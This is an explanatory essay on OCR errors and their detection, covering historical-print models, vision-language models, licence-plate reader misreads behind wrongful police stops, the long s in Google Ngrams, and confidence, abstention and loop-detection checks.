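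Adapting a model to a particular book takes much less transcription. Springmann and Lüdeling cite earlier work in which training on 100 to 200 lines consistently gave character accuracies above 95% and often did almost as well as training on a larger set. They recommend running a mixed model first and correcting its output, which is faster than typing the lines from scratch. A model trained on the corrected lines should also work on other books printed in the same type by the same printing office.

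In the same work, models trained on uncorrected OCR output always did worse than models trained on a small number of correct lines. This does not contradict Baird and Nagy, whose classifier retrained itself on its own first readings, because that classifier could already read every typeface in the test moderately well.

In *Improving OCR Accuracy on Early Printed Books*, Reul, Springmann and colleagues (2017) reduced errors without transcribing more text. They divided a book's transcribed lines in several ways, trained a model on each division, and combined the models' outputs by voting on each character, taking the models' confidence into account. On seven early printed books, this reduced errors by 50% or more in the best cases. Voting can correct a character only if at least some of the models read it correctly.

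*Ground Truth for training OCR engines on historical documents* (Springmann, Reul and colleagues, 2018) presented a collection of training material for Fraktur and early modern Latin print, to save others the work of transcribing it. According to Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026), fine-tuning usually helps most with large, uniform collections. Fine-tuning would therefore suit a run of one newspaper better than a box of unrelated pamphlets.

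A model specialised for a period can still perform poorly on a new collection. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested a model built for eighteenth-century Russian print that had a reported character error rate (CER) of 2.40% on its own data. Its CER was 26.93% on 100 new pages of similar material.

Missing lines or passages are a more likely cause of these errors than unfamiliar type. If the character errors had been scattered misreadings, they would have spoiled about 79% of five-letter words, but the word error rate (WER) was only 29.07%. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the model recognizes letter shapes.

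### Vision-language models on old print

Vesalainen and colleagues compared TrOCR, a network built for OCR, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, after fine-tuning both on eighteenth-century print. The main test used about 10,000 lines of historical English from books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

| Scans | TrOCR, CER | Qwen, CER |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 0.82% | 0.50% |
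| Black and white | 1.46% | 0.77% |

The black-and-white scans came from Eighteenth Century Collections Online, a large digital library. Springmann and Lüdeling report that an earlier project reached only about 86% accuracy on that collection. The pages differ, but a drop in the error rate from about 14% to about 1% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The effect of scan quality is less certain. The colour scans came from the Internet Archive, so the two rows compare different books as well as different images. TrOCR's higher error rate on the black-and-white scans could be partly due to the type or spelling in those books. Qwen's advantage could come from its much larger size, the far greater amount of data it learned from before fine-tuning, or both.

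The two models also made different kinds of mistakes. Qwen sometimes replaced an old spelling with a more regular one, which leaves no visible sign of an error. TrOCR followed the printed spelling more closely, but a mistake on a long or damaged line could lead to several more. A historian of spelling might reasonably choose TrOCR despite its higher CER.

VLMs do not always modernise old text. Levchenko tested 12 of them on 1,029 pages from Russian books of the second half of the eighteenth century. The books are printed in Civil type, a simplified Cyrillic that Peter the Great introduced early in that century. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the lowest CER, at 3.4%, and Llama-4-Scout had the highest in the published results, at 15.9%.

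Several models inserted letters that the reform had already abolished, such as the medieval omega (ѡ) and little yus (ѧ). GPT-4o did this in 59% of the files, while Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5 rarely did. Levchenko calls the effect "over-historicization". It probably occurs because training data mixes Russian texts from many periods without dates, so the models associate rare letters with old books in general. Faded ink and stray marks may add to the problem by making plain letters look more elaborate.

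These insertions followed patterns, with little yus often replacing an ordinary letter in the endings of reflexive verbs, where older texts would have had it. The errors reflect a language prior suited to an earlier century than that of the text. Editors usually worry about modernised spelling, and one who checks only for modern forms would miss these older ones.

A Russian prompt that listed the letters to expect and some that should be absent lowered the character error rate of several models by up to about two percentage points. A similar English prompt that didn't list absent letters raised the rate for some models.

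The amount of text shown to a model also affected its error rate. GPT-4o's CER rose from 9.2% on whole pages to 23.8% on single lines, while Claude 3.7's fell from 7.3% to 5.6%. A ranking of VLMs on old print therefore depends partly on how testers divide the pages. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date.

A VLM's low error rate on a well-known novel may partly reflect memorisation, because the model may have seen the text during training. Levchenko avoided this problem by using scans whose text nobody had published or extracted with OCR. Few other collections allow the same precaution.

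### How the choice of pages affects the average

An error rate for a collection applies only to pages like those in the sample. In Croft and colleagues' figures, the best system got 3.6% of words wrong when all five page groups were weighted equally. Its error rate was 1.5% without the hardest group and 11.7% on the hardest group alone. Garris, Janet and Klein (1997) chose pages from the US *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, to represent three levels of print and image quality. On these pages, three commercial products had character error rates ranging from 1% to 74%.

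Most researchers have some reason to leave pages or passages out:

| Test | Choice of material | Likely effect on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Random pages or articles, without text that people could not read | Lower |
| Tanner and colleagues | Some of the clearest passages on each page | Lower |
| Levchenko | A range of books and subjects, without scans below 150 pixels per inch | Lower |
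| Gardella and colleagues | A selection meant to be representative, without sensitive personal information | Unclear |

Comparing error rates between collections is risky. Karamolegkou and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute error rates of their Greek and Arabic scans because the two sets differ in how they were sampled, how the pages were divided and how errors were scored.

Even with a fixed sample, a few pages can change the ranking of the systems. Gardella and colleagues report 14 sets of results for VLMs on the 175 Uruguayan microfilm pages. Twelve had a lower median CER than the traditional system DocTR, but only five had a lower mean CER. Some VLMs skipped large parts of a page, and others got stuck repeating text, often where the page had long rows of dots.

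The archive has more than three million pages, and the VLMs' average error rate across them would depend heavily on how many contain rows of dots or other features that make a model fail.

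## Misreadings by systems in everyday use

A misread character in an old newspaper usually causes a failed search, but when a police camera misreads a number plate, officers may stop the wrong driver at gunpoint a few minutes later.

### How a plate reader works

Automatic number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles from poles or police cars. According to the California State Auditor, software extracts the plate number from the photograph, stores it with the date, time and place, and compares it with "hot lists" of vehicles that police are looking for. If the number matches an entry, the system alerts officers.

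A system reading a licence plate has to rely mostly on the shapes of the characters. Language can't help it correct a misread 3, because any other digit would be just as plausible. Most California car plates have a digit followed by three letters and three digits, so a round character's position can show whether it is an O or a zero, but position can't distinguish a 3 from a 7. Position is also less reliable on personalised plates and plates from other states.

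TheBlaze (2014) quotes a police spokeswoman as saying that the software confuses characters such as 8 and B. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) adds 0 and O, and 2 and 7. The institute, an advocacy group that is suing two cities over their cameras, also blames dirt and plate holders. In one South Carolina case, the sheriff's office blamed a tinted plate cover. The camera's angle should matter too, because a slanted view squeezes characters together, and tilting the camera lowered scores on printed pages.

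### Green v. San Francisco

*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014), a ruling of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, describes one misreading. At about 11:15 on a March night in 2009, Denise Green drove her burgundy Lexus past a police car equipped with a plate reader. The software read her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which was on the hot list.

San Francisco trained its officers to compare the plate on the car with the number in the alert, and to confirm that the number was still wanted, before making a stop. The officer in the camera car could not read the blurred photograph or see the plate. He already had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the number for others to act on and asked the dispatcher whether it was wanted. The dispatcher said that it was, and that it belonged to a grey GMC truck.

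This second check could not have exposed the mistake. A misread plate triggers an alert only if the wrong number is on the list, so looking up that number again will usually return the same match. Someone has to compare the number with the plate itself to catch the error.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim, who was patrolling nearby, saw that the first three characters of Green's plate matched and did not read the rest, although he had a clear view of the plate when he stopped behind Green at a red light. If a single error is equally likely to fall in any of seven positions, checking only three positions misses it 57% of the time. Kim also knew that the wanted plate belonged to a truck, but the city argued that such a mismatch can mean a thief has moved stolen plates to another car.

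At least four officers pointed guns at Green as she got out, and Kim handcuffed her while she knelt. The officers searched her and her car before Kim ran her full plate number. ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* reports that one officer asked, "It's not a seven?" and another replied, "No, three five zero." The stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes, according to Green.

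The photograph may not have contained enough information to tell 3 from 7, since the officer could not read it either. The software still produced a complete number, which a system with a reliable confidence threshold might have withheld. The police also failed to check the reading, and Kim admitted that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had read the whole plate. The appeals court ruled that a jury should decide whether the police had acted reasonably.

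### Toledo and Plymouth

In April 2024, a camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's license plate as a 2, according to the Institute for Justice. The camera came from Flock Safety, the leading US supplier. The resulting alert was for a stolen Chevrolet Malibu, but Upchurch was driving a red Dodge pickup. Police acknowledged the misreading in a statement posted with the video *Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024*.

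Upchurch's lawsuit, quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *‘Get the… Off Me!’* (2025), alleges that officer Adrian Wilson pointed a gun at him without first comparing the plates. It alleges that Wilson then read the correct number to a dispatcher, who told him that the truck was not stolen, but that he continued the stop and a police dog attacked Upchurch. The department reprimanded Wilson for failing to verify the plate. Atlanta Black Star reports that Upchurch has since agreed to a settlement, so a trial is unlikely to test the remaining allegations. If the remaining allegations are true, the Toledo officer ignored the result of a plate check that nobody made in the San Francisco case.

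In June 2026, a camera system's misreading of a license plate led police in Plymouth, Minnesota, to surround a Range Rover that the journalist Joel Feder was reviewing. The car had a New Jersey manufacturer's plate, 34 10 DTM, on which the 10 is much smaller than the other characters. According to the Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026), another car from the same fleet had lost its plate, 34 03 DTM, and the loss was recorded under the number 34DTM. The camera system left out the small digits on Feder's plate, so its reading matched that record.

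In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, Feder writes that the photograph on an officer's phone clearly showed the whole plate number. An officer told him that police were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. The misreading resembles errors caused by unfamiliar type more than errors caused by damage, because the image was sharp and the system seems to have made the same omission on several plates of one design.

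Flock says the system worked "correctly", according to Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*. The number it read matched the faulty record, but the software had dropped two characters. A complete number in either the reading or the record would have prevented the alert.

### Why most alerts can be false

The Roseville Police Department in California examined 1,427 alerts from license plate cameras about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies, and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct. The share of all plates that the cameras misread could be much lower than 71%, because wanted cars are so rare in traffic that even a small share of misreadings among other cars can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

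Suppose, for illustration, that cameras scan 10 million plates, of which 1 in 100,000 is wanted. The cameras misread 3% of plates, and 1 in 1,000 misreadings happens to match a number on the hot list.

correct alerts = 100 × 0.97 = 97

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.03 × 0.001 ≈ 300

About 76% of the alerts are false, although only 3 in every 100,000 scans produced a false alert. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

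| Misread rate (illustrative) | Wanted plates in traffic (illustrative) | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 in 100,000 | 97 | 300 | 76% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.3% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 30 | 23% |
| 3% | 1 in 10,000 | 970 | 300 | 24% |

False matches by a license plate reader depend on its hot list as well as its camera. Including cars stolen hundreds of miles away adds numbers that a misread plate could match, but few of those cars will ever drive past the camera.

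Misreadings are also less random than this calculation assumes. A driver whose plate differs from a wanted one by a single look-alike character may trigger alerts on many trips. Roseville's 1,011 misreads may therefore have involved fewer than 1,011 drivers.

An older count from Menlo Park, California, shows the same pattern. TheBlaze reports that the city's license plate readers scanned 263,430 cars and produced 141 hits, and that a police staff report called the "vast majority" of the hits false reads. Even if all 141 were false, the readers would have produced only one false alert for about every 1,900 cars.

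Roseville says that none of its misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the listed number, and an officer must later confirm the number on the car itself. If those checks had missed 1% of the misreads, police would have acted on about ten false alerts. The department compiled these figures itself, but they suggest that a force can use a reader that produces many false alerts without stopping the wrong people, provided that staff make the comparison every time.

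### What audits and case lists can measure

Outside audits do not always measure misreads. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers two months in 2025, when the city's license plate cameras made 210.6 million reads. Alerts from the cameras inside police cars involved 5,911 different plates. These two figures cannot be used to calculate an alert rate, because the reads came from all the cameras, including those on poles and roofs. The records of officers' actions are also unreliable, because the software enters "no action taken" whenever an officer selects nothing.

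The review found 161 alerts in which the software had read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen, so better character recognition would not have prevented them. One possible cause is that nobody had updated the record after the owner got the car back. Over the same period, alerts led officers to 337 stolen vehicles.

Flock says its cameras accurately capture 93% of license plates. The Institute for Justice applies this rate to the company's 20 billion monthly readings and concludes that the cameras make over a billion errors a month. That follows from the company's figures, but most of those errors would not match a plate on a hot list, so the total is a poor guide to the number of false alerts.

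The institute also searched news reports and court records for cases in which police had stopped innocent people because of fixed cameras. It found at least 27 since 2018 and attributes about a third of them to machine errors. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misinterpreted the data. Police had pointed guns in nearly two-thirds of the cases. Journalists and lawyers are more likely to take up stops at gunpoint than other stops, so the share among all mistaken stops is probably lower. The institute acknowledges that its count of cases is probably too low because no complete database exists.

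Cases like Green's show that one misread digit can lead police to handcuff an innocent driver, and they show which checks failed, but they don't show how often this happens. Measuring the rate would require a count of all alerts, the misreads that officers caught, and the stops that followed. The institute found that only Oak Park, Illinois, regularly published such errors. In a typical period there, at least a third of the stops prompted by Flock alerts ended with the driver's release because of data problems.

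### The long s in Google Books

Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words appear in books from each year, opened in December 2010 with data from the OCR text of about five million books. Google explains that the software often read the long s in books from before the nineteenth century as f, so "best" often became "beft". The same confusion appeared in experiments with OCR trained on modern fonts.

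Every such misreading lowers the count for one word and raises the count for another. Suppose a word made up 0.05% of printed text every year, but OCR misread it 70% of the time when it was printed with a long s. The chart would show the word at 0.015% until printers abandoned the long s around 1800, then rising to 0.05%. Its use would seem to have more than tripled when it had not changed.

Google left out books with poor OCR and counts only words that occur in at least 40 books. The second rule removes many random errors, because stains and faded ink seldom produce the same wrong word in 40 books. It is less effective against consistent errors from old type. It does not remove "beft", for example, because the same letterform can produce that error in thousands of books.

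In the month Google's Ngram Viewer launched, the blog post *GBS* (2010) reported that Danny Sullivan had found it confusing the long s with f, which turned "suck" into "fuck". This error is especially misleading because "fuck" was very rare in print when the long s was in use, so even a low misread rate for "suck" could account for most of the apparent uses of "fuck".

Zimmer (2011), in *Finding the long s*, recalls that the linguist Mark Liberman also wrote about the long s that month. The same mailing-list discussion quotes Brian Ogilvie, who discovered the problem when he noticed that "papist" was surprisingly rare in early books. Someone else asked on a language forum, *Where were "should", "shall", and "must" in the 18th Century?* (2014).

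These users became suspicious because the charts contradicted what they already knew about English. A false trend in a less familiar word could easily be mistaken for a discovery. The software misread the text, but people made the mistake of treating the counts as a record of usage without looking at any pages. The viewer links to searches of the scanned books, where readers can see the long s. As with the police stops, these examples show how the error works but not how common it is across the collection.

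Later releases greatly reduced the problem. A chart in the answer to the forum question shows many cases of "beft" before 1820 in the 2009 data and hardly any in the 2012 data. Google attributes the improvement to better OCR, and says the versions from 2019 onward also have better OCR than the first. It added another dataset in July 2024 and removed the older ones from the menu, but users can still search them. Anyone who cites a chart should name the version, because a word's apparent frequency can differ between versions.

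The near-disappearance of "beft" is only a partial test of the new data. "Beft" is not an English word, so a program could use a dictionary to replace it with "best" without recognising the long s any better. "Fix" and "flip" are harder to correct because they are real words as well as possible misreadings of "six" and "slip". Underwood (2011) used pairs of neighbouring words to decide such cases. "Fix months", for example, is almost certainly "six months". Measuring how many of these errors remain in a given release would require comparing a sample of its text with the printed pages.

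## Whether a recogniser can signal its own mistakes

A warning about one doubtful digit might have prevented the police stop in San Francisco. Many recognisers attach a confidence score to what they read, but the score helps only if wrong readings tend to get low scores.

### Where the score comes from

A line recogniser computes a probability for every character it outputs. *Context-Aware Selective Label Smoothing for Calibrating Sequence Recognition Model* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) scores a whole word by multiplying the probabilities of its characters. Five characters at 98% each give a word score of 90%. The product shrinks with length, so a paragraph of 500 characters at 99.9% each scores 61%.

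A VLM assigns probabilities to tokens in the same way, though not every service reveals them. Users can also prompt the model for a numerical confidence score. Mistral AI's *OCR 4.1*, a commercial service from July 2026, returns one score for each block of text, such as a paragraph. This can help a proofreader find a doubtful paragraph, but not the wrong digit in it.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the readings are right. For example, a calibrated VLM's answers with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time (*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, 2025). But calibrated scores do not necessarily show which readings are wrong. If a recogniser is right 90% of the time and scores every reading at 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot be used to separate the wrong readings from the right ones.

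### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a recogniser reads 10,000 invoice amounts and gives each a calibrated confidence score. It scores 6,000 amounts at 99% (60 errors), 3,000 at 90% (300 errors) and 1,000 at 60% (400 errors). Staff check every amount below a chosen threshold and correct all the errors they see.

| Lowest score accepted | Amounts checked by hand | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted amounts |
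|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 760 | 7.6% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 360 | 4.0% |
| 99% | 4,000 | 60 | 1.0% |

The first 1,000 checks find 400 errors and the next 3,000 find only 300, so each further error costs more to remove.

Now suppose the invoices are printed in a new font, and the recogniser misreads another 300 of the amounts it scores at 99%. At the strictest threshold, staff still check 4,000 amounts but find none of the new errors. The error rate among the accepted amounts rises from 1% to 6%.

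The usual measure of such a mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups readings by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of readings in the group × |accuracy − average score|)

With the new font, only 94% of the 6,000 amounts scored at 99% are correct, while the other two groups still match their scores. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 5, or 3 percentage points. A small ECE can accompany a sixfold rise in the error rate among accepted amounts, here from 1% to 6%.

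Huang and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.1–3.7% for four recognisers of words in photographs, all of them overconfident. Temperature scaling, which softens all the probabilities by a single constant fitted on separate examples, reduced this to 1.0–2.2% without changing accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than 100% probability to the correct character, raised the ECE to 18–19% because the small reductions multiplied over each word and made the scores too low.

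*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that an average can also hide groups with poor calibration. Suppose a recogniser assigns 90% confidence to every word, and gets 99% right on clean pages and 81% on an equal number of faded ones. Its overall expected calibration error is zero, even though its confidence is nine points too low on the clean pages and nine points too high on the faded ones.

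### Damage, new fonts and rare words

In theory, scores can be misleading whenever the damage or the font is missing from the training data, as they were for the toy recogniser. Evidence from real line recognisers is less direct. Huang and colleagues pooled seven collections of photographed words, some curved or slanted, and reported one ECE per recogniser, so their figures don't show whether the scores are less reliable on damaged images or unfamiliar fonts than on easy ones.

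Zhang (2026), in *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?*, tested unfamiliar words. PARSeq, a recogniser that uses its own earlier output, correctly read 85% of rare words with rare letter sequences, compared with 99% of words in the middle of the range. When it was wrong, its average confidence per character was higher on the rare words, at 0.93 compared with 0.89 on the others.

The difference between 0.93 and 0.89 may be chance, since at 99% accuracy the 0.89 must come from only a few errors. An average over characters can also hide a low score for one letter. If five letters of a six-letter word score 0.998 and the wrong one scores 0.60, the average is 0.93. The lowest score in the word is probably a better warning. When Zhang trained a program to choose between the readings of two recognisers, each one's lowest character score influenced the choice most.

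### Asking a VLM how confident it is

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, had two VLMs extract values such as dates, names and totals from invoices and advertising orders, with a stated confidence score for each value. They used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated correct values from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

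The stated scores achieved only 0.55–0.74. Asking the same question five times and counting matching answers did no better, at 0.54–0.73, because a model often returned the same wrong value every time. With either kind of score, a company that wanted at most 10% errors among the values it accepted automatically could accept no more than 7% of all values.

Jin and colleagues then trained a small program on 34 clues, including image sharpness, the share of look-alike characters, the value's position on the page, and agreement with separate OCR and a second VLM. AUROC rose above 0.9 in every test, and the company could accept 49–72% of values under the same limit. The number of similar layouts the program had on file was the most influential clue. A document's familiarity can therefore be a more useful signal than the model's own confidence.

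Many of the errors in this experiment came from choosing the wrong text rather than misreading characters. In the published examples, the text was legible, but a model gave the sender's name instead of the customer's, or the time of printing instead of the invoice date. The low AUROC is therefore only indirect evidence about confidence in individual letters and digits. Gardella and colleagues list confidence estimates for VLM transcription among the subjects that need more research.

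### Training a model to leave gaps

A recogniser could also leave illegible text untranscribed. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, tested this with 400 questions about identity cards, receipts and similar documents on which they had blurred or covered some characters. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave values that were not in the image.

He et al. wanted a model to transcribe clear characters, transcribe partly hidden ones that a person could still recognise, and leave a space for the rest. If the e in "Beautiful" is partly covered and the t and i are completely hidden, the model should keep the e and leave a gap for "ti". Writing the full word would fail this test, even though it is a good guess. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* applies the same rule to financial documents, where a value inferred from context does not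 count as a successful transcription.

To teach this behaviour, He and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a formula rewards the better ones. The formula scored clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer separately. The results are similarity scores, where 100 is perfect.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer |
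|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 |
| Trained on worked examples | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 |

GPT-4o's score of 22.8 on clear characters is too low to measure reading alone. The test also seems to require a model to sort characters into clear and unclear, so part of the trained model's lead probably comes from practice at sorting. Some of the trained model's training images came from the same collection of receipts as the test, so the result doesn't show whether it would decline to read text with a new kind of damage.

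Training the model to leave gaps did not noticeably harm its ordinary reading. On three parts of a standard OCR test, the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183 points, compared with 181, 181 and 182 for the original. Kargaran and colleagues found that most models without such training write something even when they cannot read the script.

### Accepting only stable readings

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, left the model unchanged and filtered its output. Their program gives a VLM the original image and four copies, each slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled. It discards any output too long to fit the visible text and needs at least three outputs to continue. It then finds the most common reading and computes two numbers:

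support = outputs identical to the most common reading / remaining outputs

dispersion = average edit distance from that reading, as a share of text length

By default, the program accepts the reading if support is at least 0.5 and dispersion is at most 0.4. If four outputs are "CAFE" and one is "CAFF", support is 0.8 and dispersion is 0.05, so it accepts "CAFE". If all five differ, it returns nothing, and a person can take over.

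Gong and colleagues compared this with a threshold on the model's average token probability, set to accept about the same number of outputs. Both methods accepted about 90% of outputs from LLaVA-Phi3 and about 95% from the other two models. The table gives mean CERs on a collection of 3,000 word images.

| Model | All outputs | Accepted by probability | Accepted by agreement between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
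| LLaVA-Phi3 | 110.5% | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| Gemma3 (4B) | 7.4% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| GLM-OCR | 6.3% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

For Gemma3, the probability threshold did not help, since the outputs that passed it were no better on average than the full set. For GLM-OCR, the threshold worked nearly as well as using five copies, which took 4.5 times as long as a single reading when timed on LLaVA-Phi3.

The method is best at removing runaway text. It cut the number of LLaVA-Phi3 outputs with a CER of at least 200% from about 101 to about one. But only 76.7% of the outputs it accepted were exactly right, and 13.2% of those it rejected were right.

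Gong and colleagues' method will miss a mistake that survives small changes to the image. Sabir and colleagues' recogniser misread the Times "e" as "c" at every font size, so it would probably have made the same mistake on rescaled copies. The method therefore seems better suited to degraded images than to unfamiliar fonts, although Gong and colleagues did not test the two separately.

### Pages stuck in a loop

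Repetition loops are much easier to detect. In *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop*, van Strien (2026) examined results from the leaderboard for natural-history books. Of 26 models, 19 got stuck in a loop on at least one of 2,165 pages, and the worst did so on more than 6% of the pages. On a blank page from an 1881 entomology journal, OvisOCR2 wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times before reaching its limit of 16,384 tokens.

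The software that runs a model usually reports when the model has reached its limit, but many archives keep only the text. Van Strien proposes three checks for such cases.

The shared-maximum check flags two or more pages in a batch that share the highest token count. These pages have probably reached the output limit, because every page that reaches it stops at the same count, whereas normal pages vary in length. With the token counts the server recorded, the check found all 768 pages that had reached the limit in 20 runs and raised no false alarms. It cannot detect a looped page if it is the only one in its batch, and it would wrongly flag two normal pages that tied for the longest.

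The token-count check can be used on a single page, but it requires knowing the token limit. It splits the saved text into tokens again and flags the page if the count is within eight of the limit, a margin that allows for small differences between the new count and the original. Across 19 runs, this check caught 721 of 749 pages with no false alarms. It missed some extreme loops, such as one character repeated thousands of times, because the new count differed by more than eight. The limit can be hard to find afterwards. The models' public documentation gave the right one for only seven of the 19 runs.

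The compression check needs only the text. A file compressor replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier ones, so looping output shrinks far more than normal prose. Van Strien compresses the last 500 characters of any output at least 3,000 characters long and flags it if the result is less than 30% of the original size. Checking only the end matters because a model may transcribe most of a page correctly before it starts repeating itself.

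The check caught 736 of the 749 looped pages, with 51 false alarms in about 40,000 normal pages. van Strien chose the settings on the same data, so the result is optimistic. When the settings were chosen on all models but one and tested on the remaining model, the check caught 99.6% of loops but raised 143 false alarms. On a second set of 7,650 outputs, it caught 392 of 412 loops with 75 false alarms, so about one flag in six was wrong. Tables with empty cells and rows of dots in an index also compress well. The check can miss loops that count upwards, with a new number on each line.

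A page can reach the token limit because the recogniser looped or because the page has more text than the limit allows. In a set of historical newspapers, 190 pages reached a limit of 16,384 tokens, and fewer than half of them had looped. The rest were dense pages that needed a higher limit, but a looped page needs another attempt or a different model.

None of these checks can detect a plausible error of normal length. When given the blank page, three other models wrote the sentence about the fox once and stopped. Their outputs would pass all three checks, as would a transcription with one wrong digit in a price. Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried withholding outputs based on their length, but this did not lower any model's median error rate in Greek or Arabic.

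### Comparing two recognisers

A second recogniser can expose a wrong letter or digit if it makes different mistakes from the first. Zhang compared a version of PARSeq with SVTRv2, which uses CTC, on 7,248 photographed words. They disagreed on 259, and exactly one was right on 184 of those. Both were about 96% accurate overall, which implies that they gave the same wrong answer on roughly 100 other images.

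Checking by hand every image on which the two systems disagree would mean looking at 3.6% of the images and would catch about three-fifths of each system's errors. The true share caught could be higher, because some of the errors the systems share may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Other shared errors are real. For example, both systems read the misspelled "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES", although only PARSeq uses its earlier output to choose the next letter. Zhang attributes this to both systems being trained on real words.

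Training two recognisers on the same fonts should cause the same problem. Most recognisers that have learned only modern type read the long s as f, so two of them may well both read "present" as "prefent". Agreement between two recognisers is the least reliable sign of a correct reading when the type is unfamiliar to both.

On difficult material, the number of shared errors varies greatly. The seven systems that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested all misread the same 946 of 32,892 Arabic words. Judging by the systems' median word error rates, independent errors would have produced only about 200 such words. In Greek, all seven misread 13 of 17,232 words. The systems may have misread some of these words in different ways, and comparing their outputs would still flag those words.

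Comparing two systems' output also creates a lot of unnecessary checking when one system is much less accurate than the other. In Arabic, Kraken's median word error rate was 18.2% and Tesseract's was 77.8%. A person checking every disagreement between them would have to review most words, including many that Kraken had read correctly.

Comparing two systems' outputs works better when both systems are strong. On real invoices, Jin and colleagues' program could accept about 40% of values with one VLM at an error rate of at most 10%. Adding a second VLM for comparison and a rule for choosing between conflicting values raised this to 49%.

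### Totals and check digits

Some documents repeat enough information to check a reading without a second recogniser. On an invoice, the net amount and the tax should add up to the gross amount. If the page shows 1,200 + 240 = 1,440 and the recogniser reads the first figure as 1,260, the sum no longer works. This check reveals an error but not which figure is wrong. Comparing the total in figures with the amount in words would also have exposed GLM-OCR's mistake on the shipping document.

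International bank account numbers have two check digits, chosen so that the whole number, rearranged in a fixed way, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Any single wrong digit changes the remainder, and about 1 in 97 random wrong numbers passes the check. Most names, dates and sentences have no such check.

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, these rules added little. The documents had no account numbers with check digits, and the wrong values were usually well formed. The time of printing, for example, is a valid date even when it is not the invoice date.

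An arithmetic check also depends on the recogniser reading each figure independently. Jin and colleagues told the VLMs that gross equals net plus tax. A model given that rule could fill in an illegible tax amount by subtraction, and the total would then add up even if the printed tax amount was different.
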